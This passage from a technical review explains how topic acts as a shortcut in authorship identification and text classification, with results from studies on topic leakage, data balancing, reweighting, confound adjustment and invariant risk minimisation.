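Topic can also mislead a program that must tell human writers apart. Authorship identification takes two main forms. In *attribution*, the program picks the author of an anonymous text from a list of candidates. In *verification*, it decides whether the same person wrote two texts. Police use attribution on threatening messages, and historians use it on disputed works. The target signal in both tasks is the writer's style, meaning habits of wording, punctuation and sentence structure that persist across texts.

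Writers also have habitual subjects. If one candidate usually writes about football and another about tax, an attribution program can learn the two subjects and credit any anonymous column about tax to the tax writer. In verification, the shortcut is to judge whether two texts have the same author by whether they have the same subject. This rule doesn't depend on particular subjects, so a model can apply it to topics absent from its training data.

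Topic affects even the measures researchers rely on for style. Wang describes a study in which Mikros and Argiri examined Greek newspaper articles on culture and politics by two authors. Topic significantly affected four of ten common function words, and the author who wrote the longer sentences on one subject wrote the shorter ones on the other. But Mikros and Argiri could still tell these two writers apart by style. Using only 22 measures that didn't distinguish the topics, they identified the author 93% of the time, down from 96%.

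### Swapping the authors' topics

Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, designed a reversed-topic test for attribution. They collected 508 *Guardian* articles by 13 writers on four topics (politics, society, the UK and the world). Each run split twelve of the writers into two groups of six. In training, the first group's articles might all be about politics and the second group's all about society. In testing, the groups swapped topics. They used the other two topics only for tuning, and repeated the process with 100 different arrangements of writers and topics.

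Topic narrows the candidates from twelve authors to six during training, but it points to the wrong six during testing, so a classifier that relied entirely on topic would never name the right author. Both topics appear in training, so a classifier can't fail merely because it has never seen an article about society, although a writer's style may change somewhat with the subject.

Confusing two writers in the same group suggests that the classifier can't tell their styles apart, while choosing someone from the other group suggests that it followed the topic. Six of the eleven possible wrong answers are in the other group, so about 55% of errors would fall there if topic had no influence. The fifth column below gives the actual share, calculated from the published figures. All values are percentages.

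| Features or model | Correct | Wrong, same group | Wrong, other group | Share of errors in other group | Correct in an ordinary new-topic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 style measures | 63.1 | 15.7 | 21.2 | 57 | 61.2 |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 59 | 71.0 |
| Character sequences | 70.1 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 77 | 77.3 |
| Word sequences | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 79 | 77.7 |
| Word sequences, rarer words masked | 76.8 | 7.9 | 15.3 | 66 | 77.9 |
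| The same, plus style and part-of-speech features | 83.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 60 | 82.8 |
| RoBERTa, one model per author | 57.8 | 7.1 | 35.1 | 83 | 70.8 |
| BERT, frozen | 33.1 | 19.9 | 47.0 | 70 | 37.5 |

On new topics, word sequences scored almost the same with and without masking, and RoBERTa tied with part-of-speech sequences. When the groups swapped topics, the scores in each pair were 14 points apart. An ordinary new-topic test would therefore have hidden a large difference in how much these methods depend on topic. The 371 style measures made many mistakes, so they are weak evidence of authorship. But the share of those mistakes that fell in the other group was barely above chance, so topic hardly affects the measures, and adding them to other features helped.

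Altakrori and colleagues suggest that pretrained models did badly because they represent words such as "color" and "colour" almost identically, although the spelling could help identify the writer. Limited training is another likely reason. Each writer had only about ten articles on each topic, and only the final classification layer of the frozen BERT could be trained, so the model had little chance to learn to ignore topic. These models followed topic under those conditions, but the results don't show that pretrained models always will.

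Wang reports an even larger drop in fan fiction, where Bischoff and colleagues paired each author in the test with a subject that author had not covered in training. A classifier using three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6%. Another classifier lost less than four points when the training data included a few texts with the pairing reversed and placeholders replaced the rarer words. Masking accounts for part of this smaller loss, but partial mixing also helped a lot with the Bible translations.

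### Training on several topics

If a change of topic lowers accuracy so much, training on several topics per author should help. Sapkota, Solorio and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Topic Authorship Attribution*, tested this with 21 people who had each produced texts in six genres, including emails, essays and phone interviews, on six topics, such as the war in Iraq and the legalisation of marijuana. In their main tests, the training data contained no texts on the test topic. Classifiers that used character sequences averaged 19.7% accuracy across the genres when trained on one other topic, and 45.1% when trained on all five. Guessing would give 4.8%.

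Training on five topics also meant training on five times as many texts. To separate variety from quantity, Sapkota and colleagues ran another experiment with four training texts per author, either all on one topic or each on a different topic. They tried four kinds of features in six genres, and training on four topics was more accurate in all 24 comparisons, each time by a statistically significant margin. Most of the gains were small, with a median of 1.5 percentage points. The largest was for character sequences in phone interviews, where accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.4%. Variety therefore seems to help consistently, but quantity probably accounts for most of the 25-point improvement in the first experiment.

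Even the small gain may not come entirely from topic. Each person produced only one text per topic in each genre, and Sapkota and colleagues cut each text into five pieces. The four training texts on one topic were therefore pieces of a single essay or conversation, while the texts on four topics came from four separate ones. People may write differently on different occasions, even about the same subject. Comparing four separate essays on one topic with four on different topics would show how much of the gain is due to topic.

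Everyone in this corpus wrote about every topic, so topic never predicted the author, even when the training data covered only one topic. Adding topics covered more of the situations in which a writer's habits might persist, and made it less useful to learn the words that one person happened to use when arguing about Iraq. Classifiers that used only content words were especially vulnerable to a change of topic. On essays, they scored 26.6% when trained and tested on the same topic, but 5.9%, close to guessing, when trained on a single different topic. Classifiers that used 13 simple style measures, such as sentence length and punctuation, scored 15.7% on the same topic and 14.6% on a different one.

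### Comparison texts from the same conversation

Few collections contain the same people writing about the same list of topics. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, used Reddit conversations as a substitute, since people replying to each other usually discuss the same thing. They trained models on sets of three posts: an anchor, another post by the same author, and a post by someone else. The model had to place the anchor closer to the post by the same author than to the other post.

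Wegmann and colleagues chose the author's other post at random from all of that person's posts in the sample. They made three versions of the training data, each with 210,000 sets, that differed only in where the stranger's post came from: the same conversation as the anchor, the same subreddit (a forum devoted to one theme), or anywhere in the sample.

Suppose the anchor complains about a broken kettle. In the conversation version, the stranger's post is a reply about the kettle, while the author's other post might be about a film. A model that matches posts by subject will wrongly choose the reply, and training will then discourage it from matching that way. When the stranger's post is chosen at random, matching by subject usually helps, because people tend to return to the same forums. The author's second post came from the anchor's subreddit 55% of the time, compared with about 2% for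 a random stranger's post.

We can use these proportions to calculate the accuracy of a rule based only on location. The rule picks the post from the anchor's conversation. If neither or both posts are from that conversation, it picks the one from the anchor's subreddit, and if there is still a tie, it guesses. The other rows give RoBERTa's measured accuracy. All figures are percentages, and guessing would give 50%.

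| | Stranger from same conversation | Stranger from same subreddit | Stranger from anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location rule (calculated) | 14 | 40 | 77 |
| RoBERTa before this training | 53 | 58 | 63 |
| Trained with strangers from anywhere | 59 | 65 | 77 |
| Trained with strangers from the same subreddit | 68 | 70 | 72 |
| Trained with strangers from the same conversation | 68 | 69 | 70 |

The model trained without topic control has the highest accuracy in the last column, but its 77% is no better than the location rule would score without using the text. Its accuracy drops to 59% when the stranger's post comes from the same conversation. The two models trained with topic control score about the same wherever the stranger's post comes from.

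Conversation control could create the opposite shortcut. The author's other post was in the anchor's conversation only 27% of the time, while the stranger's always was, so a model could do well by choosing whichever post was less like the anchor. With perfect knowledge of the conversations, that rule would be right 86% of the time in the first column but only 23% in the last. The conversation-trained model scored 68% and 70%, so it did not learn to rely on dissimilarity. Wegmann and colleagues also rule this out because the model's scores are stable.

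The two kinds of control score almost the same in the table, but they differ more on a harder test. Wegmann and colleagues gave the models an informal sentence, for example, and had them choose between a formal paraphrase and an informal sentence about something else. The second is correct because it matches the style. The original RoBERTa chose correctly 5% of the time. Training on sets of three raised this to 24% without control, 32% with subreddit control and 42% with conversation control. Even the best model followed content more often than style, though the test is severe because a paraphrase shares many words with the original.

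Posts from the same conversation can still differ in content in ways that reveal the author. Wegmann and colleagues point out that a post mentioning "my husband" and one mentioning "my wife" are very unlikely to be by the same person. The conversation-trained model also grouped posts by features such as missing full stops and curly apostrophes. A curly apostrophe may reflect someone's phone or software more than their writing habits, and controlling for topic does not remove that cue.

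### Better sampling or better models

Most texts don't come from conversations, so later researchers have used embeddings or topic labels to find suitable comparison texts. *A Comparative Study of LLM Prompting and Fine-Tuning for Cross-genre Authorship Attribution* (2025), for example, paired Chinese song lyrics by the same writer on different themes and contrasted them with lyrics by other writers on similar themes.

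Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, did this at a much larger scale. From each of 197,559 authors, they took the two documents least alike in content and kept the pair only if its similarity score was below 0.2. They also grouped similar documents into the same training batch, so that the model had to distinguish authors who wrote about similar things. In one test case, the system has to match instructions for making a curtain tie-back to a news report about an earthquake by the same person, when the wrong answers include someone else's instructions for making a rug, which are closer in topic.

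Agarwal and colleagues' system first retrieves likely matches, and then a second model, the *reranker*, compares each one with the query. Search engines usually train rerankers on wrong answers that resemble the query. The researchers report that these alone were not enough for authorship, and that they got the best results by mixing wrong answers that resembled the query, wrong answers that resembled the correct document, and random ones.

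The opposite shortcut, rejecting whatever resembles the query, may explain why. The correct document was always unlike the query in content, so the reranker could succeed with this rule if every wrong answer resembled the query. Wrong answers that resemble the correct document are also unlike the query, so the rule would not reject them. This explanation is an inference, since Agarwal and colleagues describe the problem only as too little information to learn from.

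On two benchmarks, the system placed a correct match in the top eight for 22.3 and 34.4 percentage points more queries than the previous best system. Those gains can't come from the basic sampling, because the earlier system already used grouped batches and dissimilar pairs with the same threshold. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the earlier system's RoBERTa-large model with language models of up to 12 billion parameters and added the reranker. The gains must come from those changes, including the new mix of wrong answers.

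Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, changed the architecture more directly. They first trained a style encoder on 27.4 million documents, using texts by other authors that shared vocabulary with the anchor document. In a second stage, they added a separate encoder for content. A generator had to reconstruct each document from its style and content representations. It also had to use two documents' style representations to predict whether they had the same author, use their content representations to predict whether they had the same subject, and generate a written explanation for each answer. The second stage used 132,000 document pairs, either by one author on different topics or by different authors on similar topics.

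They then removed parts of the system and measured how often it ranked the right match in the top eight.

| Version | Right match in top eight (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.2 |
| One shared encoder for style and content | 58.3 |
| No judging of pairs | 66.0 |
| Judging by a simple classifier, without explanations | 65.4 |
| First stage only | 52.7 |

Separate encoders account for 13.9 points, which is good evidence that the architecture matters. The carefully chosen pairs seem to have added little by themselves in the second stage, since a simple classifier that used their labels did no better than leaving the judging out. They helped only in combination with written explanations. The choice of pairs may still matter, because the first stage had already used difficult comparisons, and Man and colleagues did not test a version without them.

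The clearest evidence for sampling is the Reddit experiment, where only the stranger's post changed. But controlling for topic doesn't make a model good at identifying authors. When Man and colleagues tested the Reddit model from Wegmann and colleagues on their benchmark, it ranked the right match in the top eight only 16.0% of the time, compared with 41.8% for LUAR, an older authorship model with less strict topic control. Man and colleagues blame the influence of content. The Reddit model may also have done poorly because it was small and had learned from single posts, which contain much less evidence of style than the documents in the benchmark.

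Topic can also reveal who wrote a piece of code, because each programmer tends to keep working on the same parts of a project. In *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, Ravich and Fire (2026) trained models to verify who wrote changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They wanted to detect when someone has taken over a trusted programmer's account. Their training method can limit each batch to one subsystem, such as networking or memory management, so that the model has to distinguish programmers working on similar code.

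Ravich and Fire's best model scored 0.932 on programmers who weren't in the training data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not compare single-subsystem batches with mixed ones, so the score doesn't show whether the single-subsystem batches helped. They also don't report matching the test pairs by subsystem, so topic may have contributed to the score. A model that read only the messages describing each change scored 0.931. Linux programmers usually begin these messages with the name of the subsystem, and the cleaning steps that Ravich and Fire list would not remove it. They acknowledge that their control for topic is imperfect. Testing on pairs of programmers from the same subsystem would show how much this matters.

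### Topics that are new in name only

Tests of authorship models often keep some topics out of the training data, but a topic with a new label can still share content with the training topics. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) call this *topic leakage* in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*. They studied a collection of fan fiction used in verification competitions, where the "topic" is the film, book, game or series a story is based on. When they split randomly selected topics into training and test sets, *X-Men: Evolution* could end up in one set and *X-Men: The Movie* in the other, as could *Batman* and *DC Superheroes*.

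To reduce the leakage, they chose a set of topics that had as little in common as possible. They averaged the embeddings of each topic's texts and used these averages to measure how similar the topics were. They started with the topic that was least similar to the rest on average. Then they repeatedly calculated a *leakage score* for each remaining topic and added the topic with the lowest score. The score was the topic's mean similarity to the topics already chosen, multiplied by its maximum similarity to any of them.

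Suppose the procedure has already chosen cooking and football, and three topics remain. The similarities are invented.

| Candidate | Similarity to cooking | Similarity to football | Mean | Maximum | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Tennis | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Travel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three have the same mean, so the mean alone can't separate them. Multiplying by the maximum penalises restaurants for being so close to cooking, and the procedure adds travel. It then recalculates the scores for restaurants and tennis with travel included, continues until it has the desired number of topics, and discards the rest. Sawatphol and colleagues also tried merging the leftover topics with their nearest neighbours, but that gave less stable model rankings.

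They compared one set of 70 topics chosen this way with five random sets of 70. Selection lowered the highest similarity between a training topic and a test topic from 0.922 to 0.862 on average. They tested five models on ten splits of each set. The score below is the average of four accuracy measures, and rank 1 is best.

| Model | Score, random topics | Score, selected topics | Average rank, random | Average rank, selected |
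|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 0.927 | 0.926 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Text compression | 0.926 | 0.913 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| LUAR | 0.889 | 0.887 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Content words only | 0.874 | 0.852 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| O2D2 | 0.671 | 0.648 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The content-word model was designed to rely on topic by masking the most frequent words. Its score fell by 0.022, as expected if it had benefited from leakage. The compression model also did significantly worse. The score of O2D2, a leading system from the 2021 competition, fell slightly more than either, but it varied so much between splits that the drop could be due to chance. The scores for character sequences and LUAR barely changed.

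The best model varied across the five random sets. Text compression ranked first in two, character sequences ranked first in two, and they tied in the fifth. With the selected topics, character sequences had a clearer lead. Sawatphol and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, to measure how well the rankings agreed from one split to another. It averaged 0.92 for the selected topics and 0.86 for the random ones.

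With only five models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the improvement is smaller than the effect of one swap. The improvement also depended on the number of topics. Agreement for selected sets was 0.88 with 60 topics and 0.84 with 100, within the range of the random sets of 70. This experiment therefore provides only modest evidence that more varied topics make rankings more stable.

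Sawatphol and colleagues released both kinds of dataset as a benchmark called RAVEN and propose using the gap between a model's scores on the two to detect reliance on topic. The gap is not very sensitive, since even a model given mainly content words scored only about two points lower on the selected topics. On one of the four measures, where chance is 0.5, that model scored 0.950 on the selected topics (the figure Wang cites) and 0.961 on the random ones.

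It probably kept scoring well because the verification shortcut works on any topic. Wang notes that in the competition data, texts by the same author are more alike in topic than texts by different authors. A model can therefore treat similar content as a sign of shared authorship even when the topic is new to it. Some of the 0.950 may also reflect each author's preference for certain content words, which is arguably part of style. To detect the shortcut, a test needs texts by different authors on the same topic. Taking such texts from the same conversation lowered the accuracy of the uncontrolled Reddit model by 18 points.

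## Balancing topics across labels by dropping or reweighting examples

Most developers have a fixed collection of texts in which some combinations of label and topic are rare. If they know the topic of each text, they can balance the collection. *Subsampling* drops texts from the more common combinations until all combinations are equally common. *Reweighting* keeps every text but counts those from rare combinations more heavily.

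### Balancing the thousand texts

The thousand-text example has two groups of 450 texts, formal politics and informal sport, and two groups of 50. Subsampling keeps 50 texts from every group, or 200 in all. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 and gives each text the weight

P(y) × P(z) / P(y, z)

where P(y) is the share of texts with its label, P(z) is the share with its topic, and P(y, z) is the share with both. A formal text on politics counts 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56 times, and a formal text on sport counts 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 5 times. Each group then has a total weight of 250.

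Either way, topic no longer predicts the label, so the best predictor follows style and is right 80% of the time in every group.

Balancing has drawbacks. If the original link between topic and formality persists in use, following style lowers accuracy by 10 points. Balancing also leaves less data to learn from. Subsampling discards 800 texts, and reweighting makes the result depend heavily on the 100 texts that count five times. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the reweighted collection is equivalent to about 360 equally weighted texts.

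This example doesn't need complete balance, because style outweighs topic in every case once topic's odds are below 4 to 1. Keeping 150 texts in each large group lowers those odds to 3 to 1 and leaves 400 texts. The Bible classifiers likewise performed no worse when a fifth of the passages still appeared in only one translation. But developers rarely know how strong the style cue is, so they have to try different amounts of balancing and compare the results on texts with balanced topics.

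### Results on real datasets

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested both methods on two text and two image datasets. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with such a word, compared with 30% of the others. In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic. The shortcut, which is the closest of the four to a topical one, is the mention of a demographic group, such as women or Muslims. Toxic comments make up 16% of those that mention a group, compared with 8% of the rest.

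They compared balancing with *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), a specialised method that keeps adjusting the weights during training to give the most weight to the groups with the highest error. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent, and the text models are versions of BERT.

| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Waterbirds (images) | CelebA (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
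| Ordinary training | 67.6 | 61.3 | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Subsampling labels only | 64.9 | 51.2 | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| Subsampling groups | 68.9 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Reweighting groups | 69.6 | 72.0 | 87.6 | 84.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.0 | 69.9 | 87.1 | 86.9 |

On CivilComments, balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points and did at least as well as group DRO. Equalising only the number of toxic and non-toxic comments lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 points. That method discards data without targeting the link between label and shortcut, and it would not change the thousand texts, which already have 500 of each label.

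MultiNLI is the exception, because balancing gained only one or two points there, while group DRO gained ten. Its smallest group has 1,521 pairs, so subsampling to six equal groups keeps 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, or about 4%, compared with 19% for CivilComments. Only 7% of the MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that removing such a limited shortcut wasn't worth the lost data. They think reweighting had a similar problem, because its best runs stopped after about two passes through the data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) also reports that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

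All these scores depend on a validation set with group labels, which Idrissi and colleagues used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10 points for subsampling and 17 for reweighting across the four datasets. A developer who can label topics for only a few examples should therefore put some of those examples in the validation set.

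Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report a more recent comparison in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. The confound is the source of a text, such as the site that a clinical note came from. In the training data, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test data this imbalance was reversed. Averaged over three datasets, worst-group accuracy was 0.57 for ordinary training, 0.65 for subsampling and 0.64 for repeating texts from small groups, which has much the same effect as reweighting. The best of 15 more elaborate methods scored 0.62, and group DRO scored 0.57. Balancing also helped when the confound was genre, sex or race.

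Balancing didn't solve the problem, though. In predicting whether hospital patients would die, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0.37 to 0.47, which is still below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Tan and colleagues also warn that subsampling becomes difficult when a confound has many rare categories, as topic usually does. Two labels and fifty topics make 100 groups, so if the smallest group contains three texts, cutting every group to that size leaves 300 texts. Developers can keep more texts by equalising the labels within each topic, which might leave three texts per label on one topic and 200 per label on another. Topic still won't predict the label, although the common topics will dominate training. Neither subsampling nor reweighting can balance a topic that occurs with only one label.

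### Why large models can keep the shortcut after reweighting

A model with enough parameters can classify every training text correctly, partly by memorising individual texts. Reweighting then has little effect, because five times an error of nearly zero is still nearly zero. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that, of all the ways to fit the training data, training favours those that require the least memorisation.

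In the thousand-text example, a model that follows topic has to memorise only the 100 exceptions, while one that follows style has to memorise the 200 texts whose style misleads. Reweighting doesn't change either number. After subsampling, a model that follows topic still has to memorise 100 texts, but one that follows style has to memorise only 40, so following style now takes less memorisation.

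Sagawa and colleagues make this argument precise for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If the classifier can separate the training labels perfectly, long training without a penalty on large weights leads it to the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples. Reweighting doesn't move this boundary, even if an example is counted five times. They prove that with enough inputs available for memorising, this boundary can have an error of at least two thirds in the worst group, while the error of a small reweighted model stays below a quarter. The proof assumes that more than 99.9% of the examples follow the shortcut, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

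Their image experiments used less extreme data. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, they trained networks of increasing width on reweighted data. The worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to over 60% for the widest, even though the average error fell. Subsampling kept only 3.4% of the images, but a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

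Early stopping helps because the model hasn't yet memorised the rare examples, so their extra weight still affects what it learns. Idrissi and colleagues point out that early stopping also makes reweighting resemble subsampling. Developers often implement reweighting by drawing texts at random, favouring those from small groups. In 1,000 draws from the thousand texts, each text from a small group is drawn five times on average, but only about 43% of the texts in the large groups are drawn at all.

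Idrissi and colleagues observed that worst-group accuracy often peaked early and then fell under reweighting, but was steadier under subsampling. When they considered only runs without early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, reweighting lost 12 points, group DRO lost 10, and subsampling lost 1.5. They recommend trying subsampling first.

### Does this apply to fine-tuned language models?

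Sagawa and colleagues did not test text models. Pretraining could change their result, because a pretrained model may already represent the target signal well enough to use it without much memorisation. Model size alone seems less harmful in pretrained models. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger versions of BERT and of a pretrained image model often had better worst-group accuracy when the labels were balanced.

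But the balancing method still matters. Hill and colleagues note that repeating or upweighting examples to balance the labels can substantially lower BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. They attribute the drop to the training process, because retraining only the last layer on balanced labels restored the accuracy.

In *last-layer retraining*, developers train the whole model as usual, then freeze everything except the final layer and retrain that layer on held-out texts. Hill and colleagues varied how balanced the groups were in the training and held-out sets, and found that retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced. The benefit therefore comes mainly from balancing, and the practical advantage is that only the held-out texts need topic labels.

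Last-layer retraining can work only if the frozen layers already encode the target signal after ordinary training. They evidently did for CivilComments, where *UNMASK* (2026) reports that retraining the last layer with balanced groups raised RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy from 55.7% to 72.1%. Under ordinary training, RoBERTa did about 3 points worse than BERT, so better pretraining had not removed the shortcut. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, however, last-layer retraining averaged 0.60, while subsampling all the training data gave 0.65.

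Evidence from current large language models is less direct. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that group balancing's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning grew with model size. For Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, the advantage was 0.09 to 0.10 on a housing question-answering test, even after the researchers tuned each method's learning rate separately. The test does not measure reliance on topic, but the result suggests that balancing can still affect what a large pretrained model learns.

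### Adjusting for topic without dropping texts

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, adapted a method that social scientists use to control for confounds. It keeps all the training texts and gives them equal weight. The prediction for a new text is

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, z) × P(z)

where x is the text, y is the label, z is the recorded confound, and the sum runs over all values of z. Developers train a classifier that receives z as an extra input. To classify a new text, they run the classifier once for each possible z and average the answers, weighting each by how common that z was in training. They don't need to know the new text's own z.

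Suppose z is topic and x is only the style reading from the worked example. If a text reads as informal, the chance that it is formal is 90/130 ≈ 69% for a text on politics and 10/370 ≈ 3% for one on sport. The two topics are equally common, so the average is 36% and the prediction is "informal". The same calculation gives 64% for a text that reads as formal, so the prediction is "formal" and now follows style.

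Real texts also contain topical words, and averaging over z doesn't remove those, so the classifier has to rely on z during training instead of learning from words such as "parliament". Landeiro and Culotta encouraged this with a penalty on the square of each weight. They gave the input for z a value of 10 instead of 1, so that a weight one tenth as large had the same effect at a hundredth of the penalty. The classifier can then account for topic through z with little penalty, and it gives topical words less weight.

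In Landeiro and Culotta's first test, the classifier used people's tweets to predict whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confound. They sampled training and test sets with many different correlations between gender and city. When the correlation changed by at least 0.6 between training and testing, the adjustment and subsampling both beat ordinary logistic regression by about 20 points. When the correlation stayed the same, the adjustment scored at most about 2 points below any other method.

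In another test, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the confound was whether the film was a horror film. Only about 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films. Subsampling left so little data that it scored about 10 points below the other methods, while the adjustment was among the most robust.

They also studied a case where the correlation between topic and label changed naturally over time. They trained a classifier on tweets from late 2013 to predict the party of members of the US Congress, then tested it on tweets from 2014 to 2016. The confound was whether a tweet was about healthcare. Ordinary logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.785 where the correlation between topic and party hadn't changed, and 0.64 where it had changed by 0.4. Where the change was largest, the adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher than the ordinary one.

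Adjustment can also slightly lower performance. When Landeiro and Culotta predicted the sentiment of Yelp reviews, controlling for the type of business improved the score by up to 20%, but controlling for the reviewer's gender lowered it a little. Men's and women's reviews were hard to tell apart, so the classifier could make little use of gender as a shortcut even without adjustment.

### Errors in the topic labels

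Balancing and adjustment both need correct records of the confound. To measure how much errors matter, Landeiro and Culotta assigned the wrong gender to a growing share of the Twitter users. With correct records, adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.82. Most of this gain disappeared as the errors increased.

Errors in topic labels can undo subsampling. Suppose one in ten of the labels on the thousand texts is wrong, at random. Then 90 formal texts are labelled "sport", but 45 of them are about politics. If a developer keeps 90 texts from each labelled group, the collection looks balanced, but 74% of its formal texts are about politics.

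With one label in five wrong, the figure is 83%. The true odds that a text on politics is formal are then about 5 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for style, so the best predictor relies on topic again. Reweighting by the same labels gives the same result. Errors at this rate are plausible, since the annotators in *Can Humans Identify Domains?* agreed only moderately on topics. Developers can check a balanced collection by having people relabel a sample of it.

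### When balanced data still misleads

Balancing can also fail when every topic label is correct. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied this with causal graphs, diagrams in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Balancing works for the following graph:

topical words ← topic ← source → formality → style

Here the collection's sources create the link between topic and formality. For example, the politics texts might come mostly from newspapers and the sport texts from chat forums. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing succeeds under two conditions:

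- Once we know the topic, the topical words reveal nothing more about formality or style.
- Once we know whether a text is formal, its style doesn't depend on its topic.

The best predictor on the balanced data then ignores topical words, and its accuracy stays the same no matter how the link between topic and label changes, as long as each label's overall share is fixed. The thousand texts meet both conditions, because style predicts the correct label 80% of the time in every group.

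Schrouff and colleagues tested this graph with images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether a digit was low or high, and coloured noise at the top of the image served as the shortcut. After training on data with a strong link between colour and label, the network scored 71.7% on images without the link and 38.0% in the worst group. After training on balanced data, it scored 88.0% on images without the link and 83.6% in the worst group.

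An unrecorded confound breaks the first condition:

topical words ← topic ← source → formality → style, with source → publisher → layout

Balancing topic and formality can leave other shortcuts in place. If the formal texts within each topic come from one publisher and the informal texts from another, a model can still use the publisher's layout to predict the label. Verma's fake-news corpus had a similar problem with house style. When Schrouff and colleagues added a second marker to the digits and balanced only the colour, accuracy fell from 76.9% on the balanced training mix to 64.7% on data where neither marker was linked to the label. Accuracy for the worst group was 55.5%.

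Balancing also fails if topic and label jointly affect the same feature. Suppose formal texts always have long sentences, but informal texts have them only when they are about politics. In a balanced collection, all the formal texts and half of the informal ones have long sentences, so a long sentence still makes "formal" twice as likely as "informal". A model that learns this will make mistakes on informal political texts. Mikros and Argiri found that sentence length depended on both author and topic in Greek newspaper articles. In the digit version of this problem, the network scored 0% in the worst group despite training on balanced data.

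How well balancing works also depends on the direction of cause and effect. In the graphs above, the label influences the text, as when someone sets out to write formally. But when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text influences the label. Schrouff and colleagues gave Amazon reviews an artificial confound by altering common words. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9% and made overall accuracy stable, but at only about 58%. According to their analysis, balancing in this case creates a new dependence between the useful features and the confound, so the predictor is robust but not the best available. They recommend training on the original data with a penalty that makes the predictions independent of the confound.

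Combining such a penalty with balancing helped when colour depended on both the label and the confound, but it lowered worst-group accuracy even further when there was an unrecorded second marker. Developers therefore need some idea of where a link came from before they choose a remedy.

### Comparing collections where the link differs

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) requires training data from several *environments*, such as different websites or years, in which the shortcut predicts the label to different degrees. Training favours cues that are equally reliable in all of them, so nobody has to label the shortcut.

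Suppose topic gives the right label for 90% of the texts in one environment and 70% in another. It should add ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 to the log-odds in the first but only ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in the second, so no single value suits both. If style is right 80% of the time in both environments, ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 suits both. The usual version of IRM turns this difference into a penalty. It minimises

Σ [loss in environment e + λ × (slope of that loss at w = 1)²]

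where the sum runs over the environments and w is a number that multiplies all the model's output scores. If the slope isn't zero, the model could improve in that environment by becoming more or less confident. The setting λ controls how much this counts against it.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the success of IRM depends on how a shortcut arises. They compared three origins:

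- **Generated by the label:** they inserted a token that usually matched the label.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted token.
- **Selection:** they kept or dropped texts so that a particular feature usually agreed with the label.

Selection most closely resembles a lopsided text collection. Each experiment had two training environments in which the shortcut differed in strength, and a test in which the link between shortcut and label was reversed. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, sort news articles into four subjects, and tell thriller plots from romance plots. The model was a frozen DistilBERT with one trainable layer. The table shows percentage accuracy on the reversed test, with ordinary training before the arrow and IRM after it.

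| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

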